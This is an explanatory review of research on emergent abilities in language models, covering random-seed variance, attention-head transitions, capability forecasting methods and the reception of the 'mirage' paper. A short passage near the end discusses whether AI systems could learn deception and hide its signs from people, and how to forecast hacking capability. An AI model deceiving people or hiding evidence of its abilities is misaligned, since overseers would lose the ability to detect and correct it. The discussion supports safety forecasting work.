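Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once, so they could not tell how much chance affected the result. Rosie Zhao and colleagues at Harvard examined this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and hints marking the digit positions, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250 models at each size.

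At many sizes, the addition models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Each model answered 64,000 test questions, so the split was not noise from a short test. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. For example, if every run that learned the skill scored 90 percent and every other run scored zero, the most common score would jump from zero to 90 percent once more than half the runs succeeded, while the average would rise in proportion to the share of successful runs.

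| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size never sees the steady rise in the third column. There is a 29 percent chance that the four scores would be 0, 0, 90 and 90, which would look like emergence at the large size, and a 13 percent chance that they would be 0, 90, 0 and 90. A researcher who looks only at the average would miss that no single model is half able to do the task.

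Zhao and colleagues use this to challenge both sides, arguing that the jumps in individual runs are real but that the model size at which one appears may be partly due to chance. They did find that highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the addition models reached a minimum size of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The runs still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer. The team chose this continuous metric because an average would hide a single fatal mistake. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.13. Even though the metric gives little partial credit, we would expect many more runs to fall between the two groups if they differed only by degree.

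The paper's most striking graph contrasts a seed whose scores jump with model size and one whose scores rise steadily, but the team picked these as the most extreme of 250. The team also acknowledges in a footnote that sharing a seed doesn't meaningfully connect models of different sizes, so each curve shows a series of separate random draws rather than the growth of one model.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team approximated it for MMLU. They took the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent practice questions, most models scored near zero. With 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above chance (25 percent). With more than 20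 percent, all 80 scored around chance or better. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test for two or more peaks gave p < 0.001.

These results show less about knowledge than they seem to. The models that scored near zero had failed to produce a valid letter, and 25 percent is the score expected from guessing. The experiment mostly shows that some runs learn the answer format and others don't. The runs also shared almost all their original parameters, so they were not 80 independent attempts at training a language model.

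Another experiment shows that a model may score low because it learned the wrong rule, not because it learned nothing. The team trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model must move the main verb's "does" to the front, not the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent on sentences that separated the two rules, while some scored zero. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70 percent because the models applied neither rule consistently. In this case, making the models larger created the division between runs.

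### Attention patterns before and after a jump

With access to a model's internals, researchers can study what changes when a score jumps. Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026). They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds for each size. This part of the work required no new training because the Pythia checkpoints are public.

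In one task, the models were given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. All ten models at 160M and at 410M learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. In the run that the paper plots, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

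The team traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information each token receives from each earlier token. In the number task, one head began to focus on the previous token and another on the token to copy. To test whether such patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues used the checkpoints from just before and just after it. They ran both on the same text, replacing one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the pattern from the later one. After trying every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once, which recovered most of the improvement.

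The earlier model therefore mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right parts of the input. It had most of the other components it needed, even though it gave the right answer a very low probability. This is much stronger evidence for a real change than another benchmark curve, because the team produced the ability by altering a specific part of the network.

The test is still small, with only one example per task, and the team chose the 16 heads using the same example on which it measured their combined effect. The sets of heads chosen for different copying examples overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen heads. The timing also differed between examples, so an average over many questions would rise less steeply than the curve for one. For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" can mean a change over two billion tokens,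 though that is less than 1 percent of the run.

The team then trained new transformers on artificial tasks with a known ideal attention pattern. In one, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct pattern, these flat periods disappeared. The patterns were harder to find with longer inputs and easier to find with more heads, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right one. That would help explain why larger models tend to learn such skills sooner.

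Theory gives some support for abrupt changes in attention. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed how a single-layer network learns to copy. For the softmax attention used in ordinary transformers, they derived a discontinuous transition as training data grows and confirmed it in trained networks. With a simpler linear form of attention, the attention pattern began to form at a critical point and then developed smoothly. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes learning in stages, in which heads first compete for the same dominant pattern and then specialise one after another. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a sudden change in the words a model produces, but they trained only one tiny model, on Shakespeare.

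An abrupt change in a model's behaviour can have a gradual internal cause. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. The change in behaviour was real, but a search for a component that changed abruptly would have found none.

### Jumps over training time and jumps over scale

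The 2022 claim was about models of different sizes, while much of the later evidence concerns one model at different points in training. A sudden jump during training can produce a jump across model sizes. Suppose a skill appears suddenly after 200,000 training steps in a 70M model, after 120,000 in a 160M model and after 60,000 in a 410M model. If training stops at 143,000 steps, as it did for Pythia, the finished 70M model lacks the skill and the other two have it. A graph of final scores then jumps between 70M and 160M. If training continues to 250,000 steps, all three models have the skill and the graph is flat.

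The size at which a skill appears thus depends partly on when the developer stops training. Sudden improvement during training need not produce sudden improvement with scale, because many sudden changes at different moments can add up to a smooth average, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' small networks. A jump in performance between two models of very different sizes, such as Gopher's, does not prove that either model learned suddenly.

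Madaan and colleagues' 13B model and the Pythia probability curves are direct evidence only of jumps during training. Zhao and colleagues studied scale more directly by comparing finished models of different sizes. Du and colleagues combined the two approaches by plotting each checkpoint's performance against its loss, whether it reached that loss through size or longer training. This works only if a mid-training checkpoint behaves like a finished model with the same loss. The two might differ because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves a model. The 28 smaller models provided a check because each completed its own learning-rate schedule, but none reached a low enough loss to test the threshold.

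### From small models to frontier models

Du and colleagues' 32B model took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, by the usual approximation. That is more than GPT-3 175B and close to Gopher and Chinchilla, so its results are directly relevant to the range of scales in the 2022 collection. The largest Pythia model in the attention study took less than 1/600 as much compute as the 32B model. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were elementary and that their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

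Experiments on small models may also overstate the role of luck. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. As models grew from 4M to 134M parameters, the share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9 to 28.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed across sizes in each arithmetic task, so some of their failed runs might have succeeded with better tuning. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did.

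Results from models with billions of parameters are mixed. Across Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models, the standard deviation was below one percentage point on most benchmarks, so the scores are unlikely to form two widely separated groups. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent across a set of tasks. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight 1.3B models, even when they saw the same data in the same order. Averages over many questions or tasks can also hide a skill that only some runs have.

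Jumps in small and large models may also arise from different processes. Researchers have learned much about abrupt change from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale training, where a model sees far more data and repeats little of it.

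In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, results varied most between runs near the model size at which a skill first became learnable, and varied less once models were well beyond it. A frontier model may be far beyond that size for arithmetic but close to it for the hardest tasks it can do, which matter most for safety. Luck could therefore affect performance on those tasks even if large models are not erratic in general. Testing this directly would require many training runs at frontier scale. Repeating Du and colleagues' 32B run 80 times, to match the number of Qwen runs, would take about 79 million processor-hours.

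## Whether smooth scores predict when an ability appears

An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but anyone who knows the air pressure can calculate its boiling point. A score that rises gradually can still be hard to predict if its slope changes at a model size nobody has tried. No forecast accompanied the edit-distance curves for GPT-3, so they are evidence only about how suddenly the ability appears.

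### The challenge to smooth metrics

In the May 2023 reply to the critics, Wei agreed that a surrogate metric, a smoothly changing score that stands in for one people care about more, would be very significant if it made the more important score predictable. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could do this for exact match or multiple choice. Wei suggested looking for it by measuring the loss and accuracy of several small models, forecasting the loss of a large one, and converting that loss into an exact-match score. A smooth loss curve might imply that the score will rise eventually, but a useful forecast must also give the model size at which it will rise. Wei thought that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

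Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Li pointed out that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and concluded that the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. The paper does partly explain which metrics will, because its derivation identifies those that require many tokens to be right at once. It doesn't explain when, because calculating the model size at which exact match starts to rise sharply requires knowing how fast the loss falls on that particular task, and the paper assumes this rate instead of measuring it.

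Boaz Barak, who wrote the Windows on Theory post with the hurdle analogy, saw a more basic difficulty. A sum is easy to score digit by digit because we know what the digits should be. For many complex tasks, we may not know how to split the work into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved the task, so we cannot give partial credit before then. Even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, Barak argued, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

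### How an error grows in a two-step forecast

Wei's proposed test is to predict loss from compute and then task score from loss. A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score.

Suppose a developer has trained three small models and wants to forecast a fourth with 1,000 times the compute of the largest. Two scaling laws fit the three models:

Curve A: loss = 1.70 + 1.30 · C^(−0.10)

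Curve B: loss = 1.90 + 1.10 · C^(−0.124)

Here C is compute, measured in multiples of the smallest model's.

| Compute | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 100,000 | 2.11 | 2.16 |

To two decimal places, curves A and B give the same losses for the small models. Scores on a four-option exam might stay at 25 percent until the loss falls to 2.2, as MMLU scores did in Du and colleagues' models, and then rise by one point for every further 0.01 drop in loss. Curve A would then forecast a score of 34 percent and curve B a score of 29 percent. The losses the curves predict differ by only 2.5 percent, but the forecast gain over guessing is more than twice as large on curve A. If the threshold were 2.15, curve B would predict no gain.

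Real scaling laws have this weakness. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 training runs, on models of 4M to 34M parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but gave very different values for the floor that the loss approaches. Forecasts across one order of magnitude worked if the researchers had tuned the small models thoroughly. No scaling law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

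Converting loss into a score adds its own error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured this error separately by giving the usual S-shaped formula the true future loss instead of a predicted one. The formula's accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. Its errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

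The choice of formula is also uncertain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to loss. After the usual transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Another formula might fit the remaining cases, but a forecaster has to choose the formula before the large model exists.

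### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had published a forecast of this general kind two months before Wei's post. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its partial results.

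They also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. This time the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers estimated how often each model solved each problem, took the logarithm of that pass rate and averaged over a group of problems. The result followed an approximate power law:

−average log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

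For a single problem, this gives a pass rate of exp(−α · C^(−k)), the same form Schaeffer and colleagues later derived for exact match. The forecast therefore used a smooth measure in place of an all-or-nothing score. OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished, which makes it much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

The surrogate, the average log pass rate, can still differ widely from the average pass rate, which is the score most people would quote. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent of the time, its average pass rate is about 45 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the two pass rates and converting back gives 3 percent. Someone who knew only the average log pass rate could not tell this model from one that solved both problems 3 percent of the time.

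OpenAI also excluded the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the researchers used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. A single attempt per problem might have shown the small models failing on nearly every problem, so the result supports the critics' advice to measure rare successes, but it doesn't cover problems that the small models never solved.

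One task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, reversed its earlier trend. The task is to judge whether a bet was a good decision when its outcome suggests the wrong answer. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did far better. Wei considered this kind of reversal a great example of emergence and doubted that another metric would make it smooth or predictable.

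Outsiders could not check the forecasts, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method. The company said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped others would do the same.

### Why the loss on the right answer is not enough

In 2024, Schaeffer, his two co-authors on the mirage paper and six other researchers asked why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict when the loss is not. They tested five open model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely scores correlated with training compute within each family. Pythia provided 64 checkpoints, eight from each of eight sizes, but Cerebras-GPT provided only seven models, so some of the correlations depend on few data points.

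On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That fell to 40 percent when the team instead used the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

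The loss on the correct option doesn't determine whether a model answers correctly, because that also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1 in three successively larger models, so the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6 to 2.3. If the probability of the most likely wrong option goes from 0.0005 to 0.05 to 0.02, the first and third models answer correctly but the second doesn't. In the real models, the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rose together, but the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

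This finding limits what the 2023 paper's LaMDA test can show. In that test, jumps in performance became smooth curves under the Brier score. In the later study, using the Brier score did not recover the predictability lost when scores took the wrong answer options into account, so a continuous metric can produce a smooth curve without being a good basis for a forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't average out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them was competing with the correct answer. This is a good reason not to calculate average accuracy from average loss, but average accuracy could still follow a stable trend. If a model has an independent 60 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its score will nearly always be within three or four percentage points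 of 60 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured correlations among existing models and made no forecasts. They suggest extrapolating the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether this would work.

### When the small models score near zero

Multiple-choice tests give every model a score to analyse, but small models may score only zeros on tasks with written answers. Hu and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with their repeated sampling, which can measure success rates of around one in 100,000. They trained models from 0.03B to 2.4B parameters, fitted a curve to the results for those up to 1.5B, and used it to forecast the 2.4B model's performance.

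| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first training mixture | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second training mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first result, a relative error of 0.05 percent. The film forecast was 19 percent too high. The team fitted a separate curve to each question for these forecasts, and used the loss on the correct answers to help with questions that small models almost never solved. A single curve for the whole test overestimated the two HumanEval results by 9 and 21 percent but did better on the film task.

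The forecasts cover only a small increase in scale. The team increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the 2.4B model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5B one. The researchers fitted curves to the results on the BIG-Bench tasks where growth sped up with size, but did not forecast those results. They warned that the early part of such a curve may be a poor guide to a larger model's results, because a stronger and still unknown mechanism could take over in that model.

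Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of one task. Some models that had scored at chance began to succeed, and with more examples, even weaker models did. The team measured how capable a model had to be to succeed after fine-tuning on different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

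They based the forecast on checkpoints of the open model OpenLLaMA 3B and checked it against the 7B and 13B versions. They predicted, to within 0.1 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm), the loss at which scores would rise above chance on MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The forecasts worked at up to 4.3 times the compute of the models they were based on for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only about twice for CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

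An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. The team also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a hard programming test on which even the 70B version scored only 0.16 percent. They put the threshold about 0.15 nats beyond the 70B model, which they converted to roughly 325B parameters, with a range from 250B to 500B. So in that family, 0.15 nats separates a 70B model from one more than four times as large. Nobody can check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model that large exists. The fine-tuning forecasts also predict only when a score starts to rise, not how high it will go.

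Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast, but OpenAI started from small models that already had some success. The Snell team's method can start from models that perform at chance, which is the case Wei asked about.

### Forecasts from public results

Outside researchers can also look for patterns across existing models, without training new ones. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, does this with about 100 public models. The method summarises each model's benchmark results as scores on a few general dimensions of capability, and assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Several abilities reported as emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models. The method also predicted,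 from simpler benchmarks, how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network on the histories of public training runs to predict a model's later accuracies from its early accuracies and the probabilities it gave to individual tokens of ordinary text. After the first 20 percent of a new run, the network's predictions had an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-shaped formula's average error was 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. Averaging the token probabilities into one number made the network's predictions worse, so the ordinary loss leaves out useful information.

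That error is low partly because the scores moved little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data would have been wrong by only 3.9 points, while the network was wrong by 2.0. The error is also averaged over every later checkpoint, so it could be low even if the network missed a rare jump.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead forecast the score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They used thousands of public models to estimate a boundary that 98 percent of models should fall below, then checked it against models released later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98 percent. The boundary for hard mathematics problems kept rising as training methods improved.

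The team compared only models within the same range of compute, so this tests whether a forecast holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models. The average error in that share was 2.2 percentage points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 with a boundary that ignored compute, so compute helped less than one might expect.

### Hints and worked solutions

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made the longest successful forecast from near-zero scores by using hints to make benchmarks easier. A model saw the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model influenced each token it chose. The Stanford group included Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper on emergent abilities.

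Hints give small models scores that a researcher can extrapolate. On GSM8K, every model in the open Delphi family trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2 percent without hints. Always giving the most common answer would score 2.6 percent, according to Snell and colleagues. But when shown half the words of a solution, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7 percent.

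The team found that a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model, and that the two traded off at a roughly constant rate. Suppose raising the hint level by 0.2 helps as much as using ten times the compute. If a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 26 percent with a hint level of 0.6, a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs should score about 26 percent with no hint. The team fitted a single S-shaped formula that predicts scores from compute and hint level, with a floor for scores near zero, and set the hint level to zero to get the forecast.

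A forecast using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and hints from a stronger model came within three percentage points of a 10²³-FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same smaller models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced that error to 12 points. Across Delphi and four other model families, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

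This largely meets Wei's challenge. The forecast predicted the ordinary all-or-nothing score and reached 1,000 times ahead in compute, to a model with about a third of GPT-3 175B's compute. However, the surrogate was the same strict score on an easier version of the task, not edit distance or the Brier score.

The result has weaknesses as a forecast. The large model already existed, and the team chose its formula after examining curves for all the models, whereas OpenAI registered its prediction in advance. Chance differences between training runs also affected accuracy. Forecasts from different sets of Delphi models missed by an average of 3.3 points when the team averaged up to three runs at each level of compute, but by 10.2 points when it used only the original run. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that small transformers differ between runs.

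Worked solutions can also improve a forecast without hints. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model an expert's solution and measured how well it predicted each token, for instance by counting how often the expert's token was among its top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps in an expert's solution. The team combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible proxy metrics.

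For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted curves to early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points using the surrogate, compared with 5.9 using the loss on general text and 5.5 using compute. The surrogate gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On an easier set of school science questions, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss on general text. All the forecasts are for a single training run, so they don't show that the method can use small models to predict the accuracy of large ones.

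### Access, distance and false alarms

Another approach is to watch for the internal changes that precede an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in their random seeds and tracked when each began to continue patterns from earlier in its text, an ability called induction. An attention head that focuses on the previous token reliably formed first, and its appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

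The table compares the methods that report a measured error.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues, 2023) | A family of models, many answers per question, an automatic check | About 2.6 times the compute | 0.05 to 19 percent of the true score |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Weights, checkpoints, training examples for the task | About 2 to 4 times the compute | Under 0.1 nats in the threshold |
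| Trained forecaster (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | Public training histories, the first fifth of a new run | Up to 5 times the training | 2.0 points on average |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Checkpoints, token probabilities, worked solutions | About 18 times the training | 2.4 points on average |
| Hints from a stronger model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | A family of models, token scores, worked solutions, a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute | Under 3 points on GSM8K |
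| Internal precursor (Howe) | Model internals during training, a known mechanism | About 15 percent of a run | All 15 test runs within a 300-step window |

Outside researchers could do all of this on open models. For a new frontier model, most of the methods require weights, checkpoints or smaller models from the same family, which only the developer is sure to have. Repeated sampling and the simpler kinds of hint require only query access, but the forecaster still needs models of several sizes trained in the same way.

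A forecaster must also avoid predicting abilities that never arrive. Howe tested this with models that could not learn induction. In one artificial language, the previous-token head was useful for another reason, so it formed anyway and the warning was false in all ten runs. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour gave no false alarms. The scaling forecasts have been tested less for false alarms. In their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero, because predicting zero would be trivial. A method that predicts rising scores could give false alarms in those cases.

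Barak's objection is hardest to answer for tasks that nobody has solved. Hints and expert solutions require a worked answer, fine-tuning requires examples, and repeated sampling requires a way to recognise success. Benchmarks come with these, but a developer who wants to know whether its next model will discover a new kind of cyberattack may have none of them. For tasks that an agent carries out in many steps, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but this requires a person or another model to have succeeded first.

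## How the 2023 paper was read

Schaeffer and colleagues gave readers a cautious conclusion and a bold one. In the limitations section of the final paper, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They write that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and that "both explanations could be true", referring to their own and the rival theory that scaling laws can have breaks. But in the title of their second figure, they write that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics", without the word "some".

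"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states in its abstract that, for fixed model outputs, emergent abilities appear because of the choice of metric and not because of fundamental changes in the models. The first half of this claim is almost true by definition, since once the outputs are fixed, only the scoring can change the shape of the curve. The second half doesn't follow, because the outputs may have changed abruptly from one model to the next. A reader who remembers only the second half is left with a claim about the internal workings of language models, which the team did not examine.

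### The Stanford article and the press

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, published its article on 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint. The headline turned the paper's question into a statement. Katharine Miller, who wrote the article, contrasted the paper with an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities". She reported Schaeffer's view that we can "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". She ended by telling readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

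The team made no forecasts, so their experiments don't support that promise. But Miller was only partly responsible for the overstatement. The team had attributed the apparent emergence to the metric more firmly in the preprint than in the final version, and Schaeffer told Miller that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Quanta Magazine was more careful in February 2024, reporting in its subheading that the abilities develop gradually and predictably, "depending on how you measure them". Koyejo told the magazine that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with what the models are doing. Xia "Ben" Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, doubted that metrics would explain emergence in future models, because he expected larger ones to borrow knowledge from other tasks and models. Hu offered no test of this prediction.

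### The NeurIPS award

Between those two articles, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper one of two outstanding papers in its main track, out of 3,540 accepted papers (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). The conference announced the awards on 11 December (NeurIPS, 2023).

The announcement names the six members of the awards committee and prints the abstract but doesn't explain the choice, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee admired the conclusion, the simple derivation or the lesson about method. The committee also chose the paper before Du and colleagues published their counter-evidence in 2024. The award therefore shows that experts thought highly of the paper in 2023, but it adds no evidence about GPT-3 or PaLM. The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* (2023), a news report on the prizes, nevertheless used a subheading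 about "the mirage of emergent abilities", again without the question mark.

### Andrew Ng on sudden deception

A few months later Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, used the paper to argue against fears that AI will suddenly become dangerous. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), Ng describes how his two children tried to trick him at hide-and-seek, and his five-year-old daughter whispered her plan so loudly that he heard all of it. He expects AI to learn deception as gradually as children do, so that people will notice early and have time to stop it.

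Ng compares exact-match scoring to a combination lock, which opens only if every digit is right. His historical examples are GPT-3, which followed a series of steadily improving models, and AlphaGo, whose victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public after years of gradual progress. He is confident that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance", as long as developers keep monitoring their systems and deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

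The paper can't support the claim about time, because its graphs plot performance against model size, and a developer can train a much larger model very quickly. OpenAI introduced the GPT-3 model that could usually add three-digit numbers in the same paper as the smaller models that mostly couldn't, so the public would have had no time between them even if their scores formed a perfectly smooth curve.

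Deception is also a poor match for the tasks the critics studied. When a small model adds badly, its mistakes are visible, and a digit-by-digit score can detect its progress. Ng's daughter was easy to catch because she was still bad at deception, but a model that is getting better at deceiving people may also be getting better at hiding the signs.

### Can a smooth curve serve as a warning?

Safety-minded readers objected that a smooth curve is not reassuring if nobody knows what a model can do at each point on it. For example, nobody knows at what loss on general text a model becomes able to break into computers unaided or design a new pathogen. Fixing the last errors in a pathogen design that is 90 percent right may turn it from harmless to catastrophic.

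The reply is that smooth improvement at least makes a warning possible. Models may eventually become able to hack into computers, which is far more dangerous if nobody can tell when it will happen than if developers can calculate the necessary scale beforehand. A good test of hacking skill that gives partial credit could make that calculation possible.

Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time finishes the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 36 percent. Testers who count only finished attacks will see almost no successes from the first model, but scoring each step would show them that it is already fairly skilled and let them estimate how often an improved model would finish. They may even decide that the first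 model is dangerous now, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

This works only because the testers know the 20 steps, so Barak's objection still applies to any kind of attack nobody has thought of.

Looking inside the model might make a list of steps unnecessary, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually identify the sign in a finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. The 2023 paper gives good reason to develop better warnings, but someone still has to develop and test one for each danger before anyone can rely on it.

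### What the authors said later

The authors' statements became more cautious in 2024. In an April interview with AIhub about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda said the jump is "a big function of the metric", which allows for other causes. He also complained that some research is overhyped and hoped the paper would make people more sceptical of what they read.

Miranda added a point that the paper does not stress, which is that the model predicts sharp jumps in accuracy even when the answer is a single token, because accuracy is then the exponential of the negative loss. The paper's main remedy, changing the metric from exact match to edit distance, can't remove such a jump. If p is the probability of the correct token, accuracy is p and the expected edit distance is 1 − p, so a jump in accuracy is an equally large drop in edit distance.

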